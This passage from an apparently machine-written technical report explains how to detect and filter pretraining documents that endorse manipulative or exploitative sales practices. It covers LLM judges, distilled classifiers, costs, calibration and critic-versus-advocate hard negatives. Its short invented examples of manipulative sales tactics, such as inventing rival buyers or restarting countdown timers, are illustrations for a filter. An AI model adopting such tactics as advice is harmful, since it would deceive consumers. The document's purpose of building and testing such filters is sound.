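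The rule missed half the harmful pages, which is surprising because a single high score is enough to flag a page. This is probably because Perspective was built mainly to detect hateful, sexual and biased language, which many pages did not contain.

Maini and colleagues also took the maximum score over chunks for their embedding classifiers, small models that turn a text into a list of numbers and grade it from those. They then combined one of these classifiers with a 7-billion-parameter language model by taking the higher of the two scores. The combination caught 95% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had graded 1 or higher, compared with 77% for the embedding classifier alone and 89% for the language model alone. But its F1 averaged over all six grades was 0.36, below the embedding classifier's 0.41, so it would be a poor choice for measuring how common endorsement is.

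Longer chunks should help, because a quotation is then more likely to be in the same chunk as the author's comment on it. HarmFormer, the classifier that Mendu and colleagues distilled from their judge, is based on Longformer, a model designed for long documents. When they increased its window from 512 to 1,024 tokens, its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.85, and precision and recall each rose by 2 points. The average gain is small, but many web pages probably fit into 512 tokens, so the gain on long pages could be larger.

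Maini and colleagues also got higher F1 scores from embedding models with longer windows. The two with 2,048-token windows scored 0.44 and 0.45, and the three with 512-token windows scored 0.39 to 0.41. Those models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Longformer comparison. Neither team reports results for pages where a quotation and the author's comment on it are far apart, which is where window length should matter most.

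### Can a judge find one bad passage in a long text?

If long windows are better, one option is to have an LLM read the whole text at once. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested how well LLMs find toxic, offensive and hateful sentences this way. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments into prompts of 600 to 6,000 tokens, numbered the sentences, and asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to list the harmful ones.

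The models missed more harmful sentences as the prompts grew longer. They did best when about a quarter of the text was harmful and worse when harm was rare, as it is in the management book. They generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of the prompt, and recognised explicit harm more consistently than implicit harm. Chapter nine is therefore close to the worst case, because it is a small part of the book, comes late and implies its harm in polite language.

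Judging one sentence at a time had the opposite fault of flagging too many sentences. On the toxicity dataset, where 11% of sentences are toxic, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences but flagged 37% of all sentences, for a precision of 28%. When it saw many sentences together, the share it flagged was closer to the true share, though it often flagged the wrong ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the surrounding text helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not identify which ones.

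These prompts were lists of unrelated sentences, so the models had no argument to follow or author's view to infer. The models were also small and are now old. A current judge would very likely do better on a coherent article, but the test is easy to repeat by inserting a known endorsing passage at different points in harmless books and counting how often the judge finds it.

The wording of the question also matters. The illustrative rubric requires a separate entry, with quoted evidence, for each practice the judge finds. A judge that follows it doesn't have to average chapter nine with the other eleven chapters, although it can still miss chapter nine.

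### Filtering single tokens

The smallest chunk is one token. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes an experiment in removing medical knowledge from a model while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge, which the small models used in the experiment couldn't have learned well enough to test.

The researchers labelled the tokens in four steps:

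1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words, and picked out 600 features related to medicine.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
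4. They trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on the labels. It reads the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.

The classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web documents. The researchers then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, they removed whole medical documents from the training data. For others, they either replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder or used *loss masking*, in which the model still reads the tokens but doesn't learn to predict them.

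Filtering tokens worked much better than filtering documents. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the largest token-filtered model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also reduced biology ability less. One reason is that medical text is spread widely. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, and about half the tokens in the documents that the document-level classifier flagged weren't medical.

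Token classifiers can work well without fine-grained labels. In another version, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token inherited that label. Classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse as filters, so the method is useful for anyone who has an LLM judge but no list of features for endorsement.

### Does the result carry over to stance?

Deleting a whole management book because of one bad chapter is probably wasteful, since such a book contains an even larger share of harmless text than a typical medical document. But single tokens are almost certainly too small a unit for judging stance.

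When tokens inherit labels from whole documents, a classifier can learn that "catheter" is medical because the word mostly occurs in medical documents. That works for topics, since "catheter" is evidence of medicine except in a few jokes and metaphors. But a word like "countdown" isn't evidence that a text endorses manipulation, so the same procedure applied to endorsement could easily teach the classifier to detect the topic instead.

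According to the researchers, models trained without medical tokens could still learn to refuse medical questions because they only had to separate tokens they had trained on from tokens they hadn't. That doesn't work for toxicity, because the model has already seen the words of toxic text in harmless contexts. Manipulative advice is also written in words the model has seen in harmless contexts, so it has the same problem.

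Normalisation is also a problem for token filters, because it depends on what the author leaves out. No single token in "A restarting countdown is now standard at checkout, along with free returns" is objectionable, so a filter has nothing to remove. Removing tokens can even change an author's stance. A filter that removed words like "lying" and "fraud" could turn a critic's paragraph into a neutral description of a sales technique.

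Masking the loss on individual passages might be more promising. In the exposé, the sales script would stay in the model's context, but the model would be trained only to predict the rest of the article, including the reporter's account of what happened to the families. If the classifier flagged a quotation by mistake, only that quotation would be masked, and the article would stay in the training data. Nobody appears to have tested this for stance.

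Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the one published test of filtering whole documents to change a model's values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, they used Maini and colleagues' classifier to give each of about 500 million documents a single score. For one 3-billion-parameter model, they masked every document that scored 3 or more, about 5.5% of the tokens. On a set of moral dilemmas, both this model's choices and the unfiltered model's favoured learning and creativity above other values. Models trained with short moral reflections from the start of pretraining favoured truthfulness and justice most.

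This is weak evidence against filtering by stance, because that classifier's scale doesn't separate an author's stance from tone and topic.

### What the model sees in training

Models in training also process long documents in pieces. The models in the token-filtering experiment processed 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. If a reporter's condemnation comes 2,000 words after the sales script, the two never appear in the same piece, and such a model trains on the script much as it would on a page from a manual. It also learns to predict each token of the script from only the text before it. Minder and colleagues based each reflection on the preceding text alone, so a reflection placed right after the script would not account for the families two pages later.

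Whether the chunk on its own counts as an endorsement therefore depends on what the score is for. The judge needs the whole article to describe what its author recommends. The right unit may instead be the stretch of text that a model processes at once if the score is meant to predict what the model will learn.

Maini and colleagues took this idea furthest when they had a language model rewrite harmful pages. Their prompts required every sentence to be safe when read on its own, with an explanation next to each sensitive idea. Rewriting the exposé that way would solve the chunking problem but spoil the article, since the script is disturbing partly because the reporter presents it without comment.

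### Giving chunks their context back

The remedy that takes the least compute is to put the document's title and opening lines before every chunk. Adding "The firm that sold headstones at funerals" would help a classifier recognise the script as a quotation. With a 512-token window, 50 tokens of context leave 462 for the chunk, so the classifier has to process about 11% more chunks. Titles can also mislead, since a book called *Selling with Integrity* may still endorse manipulation.

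A summary is more informative, but it can lead the classifier to score a bad passage too leniently. This may happen with chapter nine of the management book if every chunk starts with "Sound advice on running a team". The summary should state the document's type and whom it quotes, as in "Investigation; quotes a firm's sales script", but give no overall verdict. An LLM must read about as much to summarize a document as to grade it, so summarizing a whole corpus takes too much compute.

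*Overlapping chunks* keep a quotation together with the words that introduce it. If each 512-token chunk repeats the last 128 tokens of the one before, any passage of up to 128 tokens appears complete in at least one chunk. This adds about a third to the computation. The extra chunks also create more chances for an error under the maximum rule, although neighbouring chunks will often share the same error. Overlap doesn't help with the exposé if the script is long or the condemnation is pages away.

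The strongest remedy is to have an LLM judge read in full every document the classifier flags. If a corpus has 10,000 documents of 20 chunks each, and 200 of those documents endorse a target practice, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate per chunk and independent errors would flag about 2,000 documents, a fifth of the corpus. That is still too much for the judge to read when the corpus is very large and its texts are long, but most web pages are far shorter and would produce far fewer false alarms.

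The judge reads only the documents that the classifier flags, so it can't recover the ones the classifier missed. If the classifier finds 95% of the endorsing documents and the judge confirms 90% of those, together they find about 86%. The classifier's threshold should be low, and someone should check a random sample of the documents it didn't flag.

The judge should be given the full text with the flagged chunks marked, so that it doesn't overlook them, and should answer the rubric's questions about each one. In the exposé, it would find that the script belongs to the firm and that the reporter opposes it. In the management book, it would confirm the endorsement and record its location in chapter nine, so that anyone filtering the corpus can remove that chapter and keep the other eleven.

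## How do the judge's labels become a classifier cheap enough for a whole corpus?

The best-known example of distillation at this scale is FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages that Penedo and colleagues released in 2024. They had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, grade about 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a model of about 110 million parameters to reproduce the grades and used it to filter a web corpus far too large for the judge to grade. The usual filter keeps pages that score 3 or higher. Developers of several other large corpora have since filtered their data in much the same way.

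The recipe has six steps, and they would be the same for endorsement:

1. *Sampling*: choose the documents that the judge will grade.
2. *Judging*: run the judge on them and compare some of its grades with people's.
3. *Splitting*: divide the graded documents into sets for training, development and testing.
4. *Training*: fit the small model to the grades.
5. *Calibrating*: convert its raw scores into probabilities that hold for the corpus.
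6. *Thresholding*: pick the score above which a document counts as endorsing.

Sampling documents and training a classifier are harder for endorsement than for educational value, because documents that endorse manipulation or exploitation are probably rare and can look just like ordinary business writing.

### What a billion documents would cost

At the prices Han and Kim paid in 2026, judging costs 0.1824 cents per request. The small classifiers that Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) describe in *Judging Quality Across Languages* grade the educational value of about 11,000 documents a minute on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. The documents average 690 tokens each.

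The calculation below assumes that an hour on such a chip costs $2, which seems about right. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) needed about 15,600 hours on the newer H100 to train a model. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training a model of that size at $35,000. If both runs took the same number of hours, an hour cost $2.24.

| | Judge grades everything | Judge grades a sample, classifier does the rest |
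|---|---|---|
| Documents judged | 1 billion | 500,000 |
| Cost of judging | $1,824,000 | $910 |
| Cost of classifying | – | $3,030 (1,515 hours) |
| Total | About $1.8 million | About $3,900 |

Han and Kim's texts were mostly shorter than a web page, so judging could easily cost three times as much, bringing the totals to $5.5 million for the judge and about $5,800 for the classifier. Ali and colleagues' model also produces six scores per document, and if they counted each score separately to get 11,000, classifying would cost about $18,000. The classifier would still be around a hundred times cheaper than the judge.

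Checking the result against human labels may well cost more than the computing. Giving 2,000 test documents three labels each, at two minutes a label, takes 200 hours, which costs $5,000 at $25 an hour.

A researcher who only wants to know how common endorsement is can skip the classifier and have the judge grade a random sample. Ceron and colleagues did this to measure political leaning, using two mid-sized LLMs on about 1.4 million documents. A classifier is worth building when someone needs a score for every document.

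### Finding enough endorsing documents

If 0.2% of documents endorse a target practice, a random sample of 500,000 contains about 1,000 that do. Most will probably concern common practices like false scarcity, and only a handful may concern targeting the bereaved. Even for educational value, top grades are rare. Ali and colleagues wanted 100 documents with each grade from FineWeb-Edu's 450,000 graded documents, but found only 11 with a 5.

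Mendu and colleagues dealt with the rarity of harmful pages by judging far more pages than they used. Their judge graded three million pages, and they selected 258,000 of them to build HarmFormer, leaving out most of the safe pages and balancing the rest by source, harm and topic. Judging three million pages at Han and Kim's price would cost about $5,500, so the method is affordable for detecting endorsement too.

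Maini and colleagues instead added 9,000 toxic examples from other sources to 30,000 web pages. The examples came in equal parts from the forum 4chan, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, and a set of toxic comments. That makes sense for a general safety filter but would be a mistake here. If many of the positive examples are abusive, the classifier will learn to treat abuse as a sign of endorsement, but abuse in business writing more often comes from an angry customer.

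To remove text related to biological weapons from a corpus of over 400 million documents, O'Brien and colleagues first searched for 6,178 technical terms. Llama 3.3 70B had extracted the terms from research papers that experts had marked as relevant. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the corpus without further checks. In the full version of the pipeline, a classifier then checked the remaining 8%.

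This works for virology because the field has words that people rarely use for anything else, such as "betaarterivirus". Manipulative advice has no such vocabulary. Here is an invented example from a guide for estate agents:

> Mention that another couple is coming back for a second look. It needn't be true. Most people will make up their minds by the evening.

No usable blocklist would contain any of these words. A list built from words like "scam", "dark pattern" and "fake urgency" would mostly find text by critics, because critics need a name for the practice, while sellers describe what to do without naming it. Even a very accurate classifier can't recover text that the first stage misses.

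O'Brien and colleagues report that their list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set. But that set consisted of scientific papers, rewritten versions of them, and web pages the list had already flagged, so the figure doesn't measure how many relevant web pages contain no listed terms.

There isn't much need for a word list. The pipeline used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Running the classifier on every pretraining document instead of 8% of them would have raised that to roughly 3%, or less if documents full of technical terms are longer than average.

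*Embedding search* is a better way to find documents for the judge. An embedding model gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. A researcher could collect 20 endorsing passages for each practice, search ten million documents for the thousand closest to each passage, and have the judge grade those. The documents the judge confirms would then be starting points for the next search. Searching from the passage about the second couple should find other advice about imaginary rivals, even if it is about cars and shares almost no words with the passage.

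The search will also return many texts that criticize manipulation or exploitation, because embeddings tend to reflect a text's topic more than its stance. These texts are useful because the classifier needs *hard negatives*, documents that resemble endorsing ones in topic and wording but don't endorse the behavior.

*Active learning* uses the classifier to select the documents the judge grades next. The researcher trains a first version on perhaps 20,000 graded documents, scores a million more, and sends the judge those for which the classifier's predictions are least certain. After a few rounds of retraining, most of the documents sent to the judge are borderline cases. This method misses documents that the classifier scores confidently but wrongly. If the estate agent's guide gets a score of 0.01, active learning won't send it to the judge.

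Both methods find documents that resemble ones the researcher already has, so part of every batch, say a fifth, should be drawn at random. The researcher should also record how each document entered the sample, because the later steps depend on it.

### Checking the judge before copying it

Before using their LLM judges, Ali and colleagues tested them against human labels. Three of their 15 annotators labeled each of 511 English pages, which covered all six grades. In a pilot, some annotators partly misunderstood the task despite having written guidelines, so the researchers held a training session. Afterwards, at least two of the three annotators agreed on 78.5% of pages. The researchers then translated the pages into 35 languages and had 12 LLMs grade them.

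The judges were ranked by *Spearman correlation*, which measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the documents, regardless of the exact scores they give. The best judges reached about 0.7, and the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, only 0.46. Gemma 3 27B ranked pages best, though it was fairly poor at giving the exact grade. That is acceptable for a filter, because the researcher can move the threshold.

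For endorsement, rank correlation has the same weakness as weighted kappa, so the comparison should also include precision and recall at the boundary.

The three best judges from different model families then graded up to 500,000 pages in each language, about 14 million in total. This was more than necessary, since the small models stopped improving at around 500,000 training pages across all languages. On average, the small models agreed with people slightly better than the judges did. Ali and colleagues attribute some of this to the small models' fractional scores, which avoid ties, and some to the embedding model they are built on.

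A small model can also be more accurate than its judge because training averages out random mistakes. If the judge misgrades 5% of documents at random, the mistakes mostly cancel over half a million examples. But the classifier learns the judge's consistent mistakes, such as misgrading nearly every news report that quotes a manipulator.

### Splitting and training

All pages from one website should go in the same split, as with the rubric's development set, and so should all versions of one text. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite each relevant paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, so that their classifier wouldn't only recognise research papers. They kept all versions of a paper in the same split so that the classifier wasn't tested on content it had been trained on.

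Rewriting can introduce a new clue to the label, though. In O'Brien and colleagues' training set, 68% of the relevant documents were machine-rewritten, compared with 14% of the others. A classifier could improve its score on such data just by recognising a language model's prose. There is no evidence that theirs did, but anyone who rewrites endorsing documents should rewrite about the same share of the non-endorsing ones.

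There are two common ways to train the small model. Ali and colleagues kept an embedding model fixed and trained only a small *head*, the final layers that turn the embedding into a score. The head has under 1% of the parameters, so several heads can use the same document embedding with almost no extra computation. Mendu and colleagues trained every parameter of their model, HarmFormer, which has 149 million parameters and five heads. Each head covers one kind of harm and labels text as Safe, Topical or Toxic.

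A fixed embedding works well for educational value but will probably do worse on stance if embeddings mainly reflect topic. Fine-tuning the whole model is safer for endorsement and still takes little compute at this size. The five-headed design would also suit endorsement, with a head for each target practice and separate labels for "opposes" and "takes no side". If the only labels are "endorses" and "everything else", the second group is mostly recipes and match reports, so the model gets little training in telling critics from advocates.

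Existing harm classifiers don't remove the need for training. Maini and colleagues found that the safety classifier Llama Guard caught 26% of the web pages that GPT-4o-mini had graded 3 or higher for harm, and a profanity checker caught 9%. Mendu and colleagues tried HateBERT, a hate-speech model, on their test pages and got an F1 of 0.39. After training on their judge's labels, it reached 0.81, close to the 0.82 and 0.83 of two other models with the same window, so the labels mattered much more than the choice of model.

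Maini and colleagues' classifiers predict a grade from 0 to 5. They worked better when trained to treat the grades as six separate classes than when trained to predict a number that was then rounded, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. A plausible reason is that when a page could be either satire or open advocacy, a model that outputs one number will predict a grade in between, while a model with separate classes can split its probability between the extremes.

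Most pages had a grade of 0, so a model could do well by almost always predicting 0. To prevent this, Maini and colleagues gave mistakes on higher-graded pages more weight in training, by a factor of 100 for their larger models. They chose high weights to catch more unsafe text, even though this lowered F1. For the same reason, they used the higher of two classifiers' scores as the final score.

This helped more with detecting a problem than with grading its severity. One of the larger models gave a score of 1 or higher to 92% of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had graded 1 or higher, but gave a score of 3 or higher to only 52% of those that GPT-4o-mini had graded 3 or higher. On an endorsement scale, a classifier with the same fault might detect that a page is about fake deadlines but miss that it recommends them.

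### What an F1 of 0.85 measures

HarmFormer's F1 of 0.85 for finding Toxic pages measures how well it reproduces the labels of the judge, GPT-4o. It isn't directly comparable with the judge's own F1 of 0.83, because Mendu and colleagues tested the judge against human experts.

| Harm | F1 of the judge, against experts | F1 of HarmFormer, against the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
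| Ideological harm | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Toxic overall | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The row for self-inflicted harm shows that close agreement with the judge doesn't guarantee accurate labels. HarmFormer reproduces the judge's labels very well, but the experts disagreed with about 40% of the judge's Toxic labels in this category. That figure comes from a small sample, in which the experts labelled only 12 pages Toxic.

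For hate, the judge's and HarmFormer's errors probably add up. The judge found 61% of the pages that experts called Toxic, and HarmFormer found 44% of the pages that the judge called Toxic. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, both models catch only about 27% of the experts' Toxic pages. HarmFormer's share could well be higher, because clear cases are easy for both models and it may catch some pages that the judge missed. Nobody has published a direct comparison between HarmFormer and the experts. The results for hate and ideological harm are the best guide to how well a classifier would detect endorsement, because these categories depend most on a page's stance.

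HarmFormer's precision of 0.88 also applies only to its test set, which has a far larger share of harmful pages than the web does. If a third of the test pages are Toxic, a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 imply that HarmFormer wrongly flags 5.5% of the other pages. In a corpus where 3% of pages are Toxic, which is within the range that Mendu and colleagues measured, the same error rates would give a precision of about 31%. The real precision would be higher, because most of the safe pages they left out of the test set would have been easy to classify. Because precision depends so much on the mix of pages, a classifier for endorsement needs to be tested on human-labelled pages whose relation to the corpus is known.

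### From raw scores to a threshold

A classifier's score usually looks like a probability, but training on an unusual mixture of documents distorts it. If endorsing documents count w times as much as others in training, a document with a true probability p of endorsing gets a score q such that

q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p).

Maini and colleagues used a factor of 100, with which a document with a 1% chance of endorsing would score about 0.5. Keeping all the endorsing documents and only one in 100 of the others has the same effect. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 in the training mixture but 0.04 to 1 in the corpus, a probability of just under 4%.

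Dividing the odds by w corrects this if the classifier is otherwise accurate. In practice, researchers fit the correction on held-out documents with human labels. They choose a and b so that a × s + b gives the right log-odds for the corpus, where s is the log-odds of the raw score. They then check whether about 30% of the documents with a corrected score of 0.3 endorse a target practice. If the held-out documents weren't drawn at random, they need weights. A document from a group in which people labeled one in ten should count ten times.

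Raw thresholds don't transfer from one classifier to another. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in their final training stage. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used 0.939 to filter weapons text.

Choosing a threshold requires an estimate of recall, which is difficult when endorsement is rare. In a random sample of 2,000 documents, only about ten might endorse anything. It is more efficient to sort the documents by score and have people read some from each band. In this invented example, the classifier has scored a million documents:

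| Score | Documents | Read by people | Endorsing among those read | Estimated total endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 4,000 | 400 | 240 | 2,400 |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 40,000 | 400 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Below 0.05 | 956,000 | 1,200 | 1 | 800 |

At a threshold of 0.5, precision is 60% and recall is 46% (2,400 out of 5,200). Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduces precision to 10% and raises recall to 85%.

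The 85% recall estimate depends heavily on the single endorsing document that readers found in the bottom band. If they had found none, the estimate would be 100%, and with two it would be 73%. Claims of high recall for a rare attribute often rest on a few such documents, so they should come with a confidence interval.

The threshold also determines the cost of having a judge reread everything the classifier flags. At 0.18 cents per flagged document, rereading would cost about $7,300 for a corpus of a billion documents at the higher threshold and $80,000 at the lower one.

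### Does the judge improve on its own classifier?

Rereading seems bound to help, but Chen and colleagues' experiment is a warning. They compared several ways of finding the weapons text that they wanted to remove:

- a small language model that they fine-tuned on labelled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with a written set of rules in its prompt
- a pair of language models, one of them specialised in harmful text, which flag a document if the specialist predicts its words much better than the other does
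- FastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at single words and pairs of words
- a search for particular names.

On test documents, the prompted Claude model did best, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second step after the small model. When they trained language models on the filtered data, the two-step filter did worse than the small model alone. Models trained on its output scored slightly higher on questions about weapons, although the filter was meant to lower those scores.

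Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents partly explain this result. They had no labelled web pages, so they used answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to harmful and harmless science questions, and real pages are messier than those answers. They also suggest that harm may be too subtle to convey in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples.

The experiment was about knowledge, the judge is now old, and the difference was small. Still, a score of 0.96 on machine-written test documents was a poor guide to how the judge would do on the corpus. Before paying for the judge to do a second reading, researchers should have people label a few hundred real documents that the classifier flagged, and check that the judge rejects the right ones.

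Comparing two language models would be a poor way to score text for endorsement. A model specialised in manipulative sales guides would also predict honest sales guides unusually well because they share so many phrases, so the score would mostly measure how much a page sounds like a sales blog.

### What does the small model learn?

The distilled classifier could also respond to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) provides good evidence that classifiers of this kind do. The two researchers had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages to read like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, about 5 to 7%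 of the pages that had failed the threshold of 3 passed it after rewriting.

A tidier page may be a little more educational, so some of the increase may be justified. But some of the bias seems to come from the judge. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose 100 pages from those whose scores had changed most and had three people grade each one. Their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of an LLM judge with the same instructions. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages, whose scores changed less.

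In business writing, the equivalent error would be to mistake a brisk, helpful tone for endorsement, or a sober tone for neutrality. For example, a consumer guide that tells shoppers how to test a countdown timer reads like a sales blog, and Carr's defence of bluffing reads like a journal article.

There is also direct evidence that stance is hard for small models. Ceron and colleagues tried fine-tuned encoders (small models that read a whole text and classify it) on political leaning, and report in a footnote, without scores, that none performed well on their documents. One was ModernBERT, the same kind of model that O'Brien and colleagues used to find biology text. Such a model probably does better when technical terms indicate the right label than when the label depends on the author's position. But Yang and colleagues' small classifier recognised stance well on unseen topics, though in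 texts that argue openly. Small encoders may well be able to learn endorsement, but this can't be assumed without testing for shortcuts.

The most useful test is to change the style and keep the stance. Researchers can take 500 labelled documents, have a language model rewrite each one as an office memo, a chatty post and a textbook passage, and count how many cross the classifier's threshold in either direction. Wikipedia style would be a bad choice because it easily turns "Add a countdown that restarts" into "Some retailers use countdowns that restart", which is no longer advice, so the score should fall. Someone has to check that each rewrite keeps the original stance.

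The opposite test keeps the style and reverses the stance, as in this invented pair:

> Let the clock restart for each new visitor, and check it in a private window.

> Never let the clock restart for each new visitor, and check it in a private window.

A classifier that gives both sentences the same score has learned the topic. A cruder test is to scramble the words in a document. If the score hardly changes, it can't depend much on who does what to whom.

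A FastText model trained on the same labels is a useful baseline. If it scores close to the encoder on the test set, the words alone are nearly enough to predict the labels, and a high score on that set is weak evidence that the encoder recognises stance. The test set then needs more documents that criticise a practice in the language of its sellers, and more *hard positives*, documents that endorse a practice in respectable language without any warning words.

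The judge should be run on the same tests. If its grades also change with the style, the problem is in the rubric or the judge, and training the classifier on more of the judge's labels would just reinforce the bias. If only the classifier's scores change, the obvious fix is to add the failed rewrites to the training set and use new documents for the next test.

If that doesn't work, the encoder may be too small for the task. At the speed Idahl and colleagues report for their 4-billion-parameter model, labelling a billion documents would cost about $21,000 at $2 an hour. That is several times the encoder's cost but only about 1% of the judge's.

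## How do you check that critics and teachers are not flagged?

When endorsement is rare, most of the documents a classifier flags can be mistakes, as the first section's example showed. If 0.5% of a corpus endorses a target practice, and a classifier catches 80% of those documents but also flags 2% of the others, about 83% of the documents it flags are mistakes.

| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
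| Endorse | 500 | 400 |
| Don't endorse | 99,500 | 1,990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,390 |

Only 400 of the 2,390 flagged documents, about 17%, endorse manipulation or exploitation. Catching every endorsing document would raise that share to 20%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% would raise it to 67%.

The harm done by the 1,990 mistakes depends on which documents are wrongly flagged. Suppose 1,000 of the non-endorsing documents discuss the practice, mostly to criticise it or warn people, so a third of all the writing on the subject endorses it. A classifier that spreads its mistakes evenly flags 20 of those 1,000. After a developer deletes everything it flags, 9% of the remaining writing on the subject endorses the practice. Another classifier with the same error rates might flag 900 of the 1,000 and few of the other non-endorsing documents. Deleting everything it flags leaves 100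 endorsing and 100 non-endorsing documents on the subject, which raises the endorsing share from a third to half.

Both classifiers would have a false-positive rate of 2% on a random test set. A random sample of 2,000 documents would include only about 20 that discuss the practice without endorsing it. Someone who read all 40 or so false positives might notice that one classifier flags critics, but 20 documents are too few to show whether it wrongly flags court records, memoirs or news reports.

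The choice of harmless examples can make a classifier look much better than it is. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that its classifier for chatbot prompts wrongly flagged 1.1 to 1.4% of harmless prompts on average and none of the maths or coding ones, but maths problems are easy to tell from harmful requests. *Exstill* (2026) compares six such classifiers on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and they flagged between 7% and 90%. Two of the six had F1 scores for unsafe content within one point of each other, yet one flagged 7% of these prompts and the other 82%. The classifier that flagged 7% was the developers' own product, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

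### Nine kinds of hard negative

A test for endorsement therefore needs a deliberately collected set of hard negatives. Gligorić and colleagues list journalism, research, teaching, legal proceedings and personal testimony as settings where people repeat harmful words without endorsing them. The table adds business writing to that list, with invented examples.

| Kind of writing | Example | Where to look |
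|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection advice | "He'll say the discount ends when he leaves. Let him leave." | Regulators, consumer groups, money columns |
| Investigative report | "Trainees learned to ask first whether the customer lived alone." | News archives, broadcast transcripts |
| Research on dark patterns | "In the second version, users had to dismiss four screens before they could cancel." | Open-access papers, regulators' studies |
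| Court record | "The witness had told her that another buyer was coming. He accepted that there was no other buyer." | Public court and tribunal databases |
| Business-ethics teaching case | "Priya will hit her target if the booking fee stays off the first page. What should she do?" | Open textbooks, course websites |
| Memoir of a former fraudster | "I always asked about the grandchildren first. It worked, and I'm ashamed of how proud I was." | Book extracts, interviews, talks |
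| Satire | "To cancel, visit our office on any 30 February." | Humour magazines, parody sites |
| Fiction | "'Nobody leaves without signing,' said Doyle, and straightened the boy's tie." | Out-of-copyright novels, online story archives |
| Support for victims | "He said your family would be ashamed of you. That line was in his script, and it works on careful people too." | Charities, helplines, victims' forums |

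It is better to search these sources for practitioners' terms, such as "retention script" or "closing technique", than for critics' words like "scam".

Researchers should also look for hard negatives in the corpus itself, because pages from hand-picked websites may be tidier than the average page. The over-inclusive prompt that Mendu and colleagues used to find candidate pages would work here too. They tested it on about 200 pages, which they had found by searching for each topic while developing their taxonomy, and it caught them all. It could still miss unusual pages, which is a reason to use hand-picked websites as well.

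People have to label every document, because the kind of writing doesn't determine whether it endorses a practice. A former fraudster may still be promoting his methods, and a course reader that reprints Carr's defence of bluffing includes an endorsement. Documents that turn out to endorse a practice can serve as hard positives.

### Labelling without the classifier's help

Annotators should read the whole document and apply the rubric without seeing the classifier's score or the LLM judge's grade. They also shouldn't know which documents were collected as hard negatives, because they might then answer "doesn't endorse" by default. Mixing in documents that do endorse manipulation or exploitation, from the same kinds of sources, prevents this.

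Each label should come with a note of whose words the document quotes and what the author thinks of those words. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for tests involving quotation. If the classifier later fails on court records, the notes will show whether quoted testimony is the problem.

The classifier mustn't influence which documents enter the set either. If researchers collect only non-endorsing documents that it flagged, its false-positive rate on the set will be 100%, however good it is. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Two annotators labelled 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. This is strong evidence that such filters delete acceptable text, but the figure may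 not hold for everything the filters flag, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and other safety models disagreed.

Checking labels only after the classifier fails also introduces bias. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its safety classifier sometimes flags educational discussion because it confuses mentioning a subject with endorsing harm. It also argues that a notable share of the apparent false positives had debatable labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) concludes that most of its classifier's apparent misses came from labelling mistakes in the benchmarks. Both could be right, but correcting only the labels that count against a classifier can only raise its score. A fairer audit would have people reread equal numbers of the classifier's apparent mistakes and successes, without knowing which are which.

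Satirical passages should count towards the pass mark only if the annotators agree about them, and the rest are worth reporting separately. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck, a well-known test for hate speech classifiers, because people disagree about whether a joke is hateful. It is usually easier to tell whether a satirist means what he says, but readers still miss irony.

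### Keeping the set out of training

The simplest way to keep the test documents out of training is to collect them before anyone samples training data, then exclude their websites from that sample. News stories and court judgments often appear on several websites, so a program should also search the training set for documents that share long runs of words with a test document. The same applies to the rubric's examples and to any documents used to revise the rubric.

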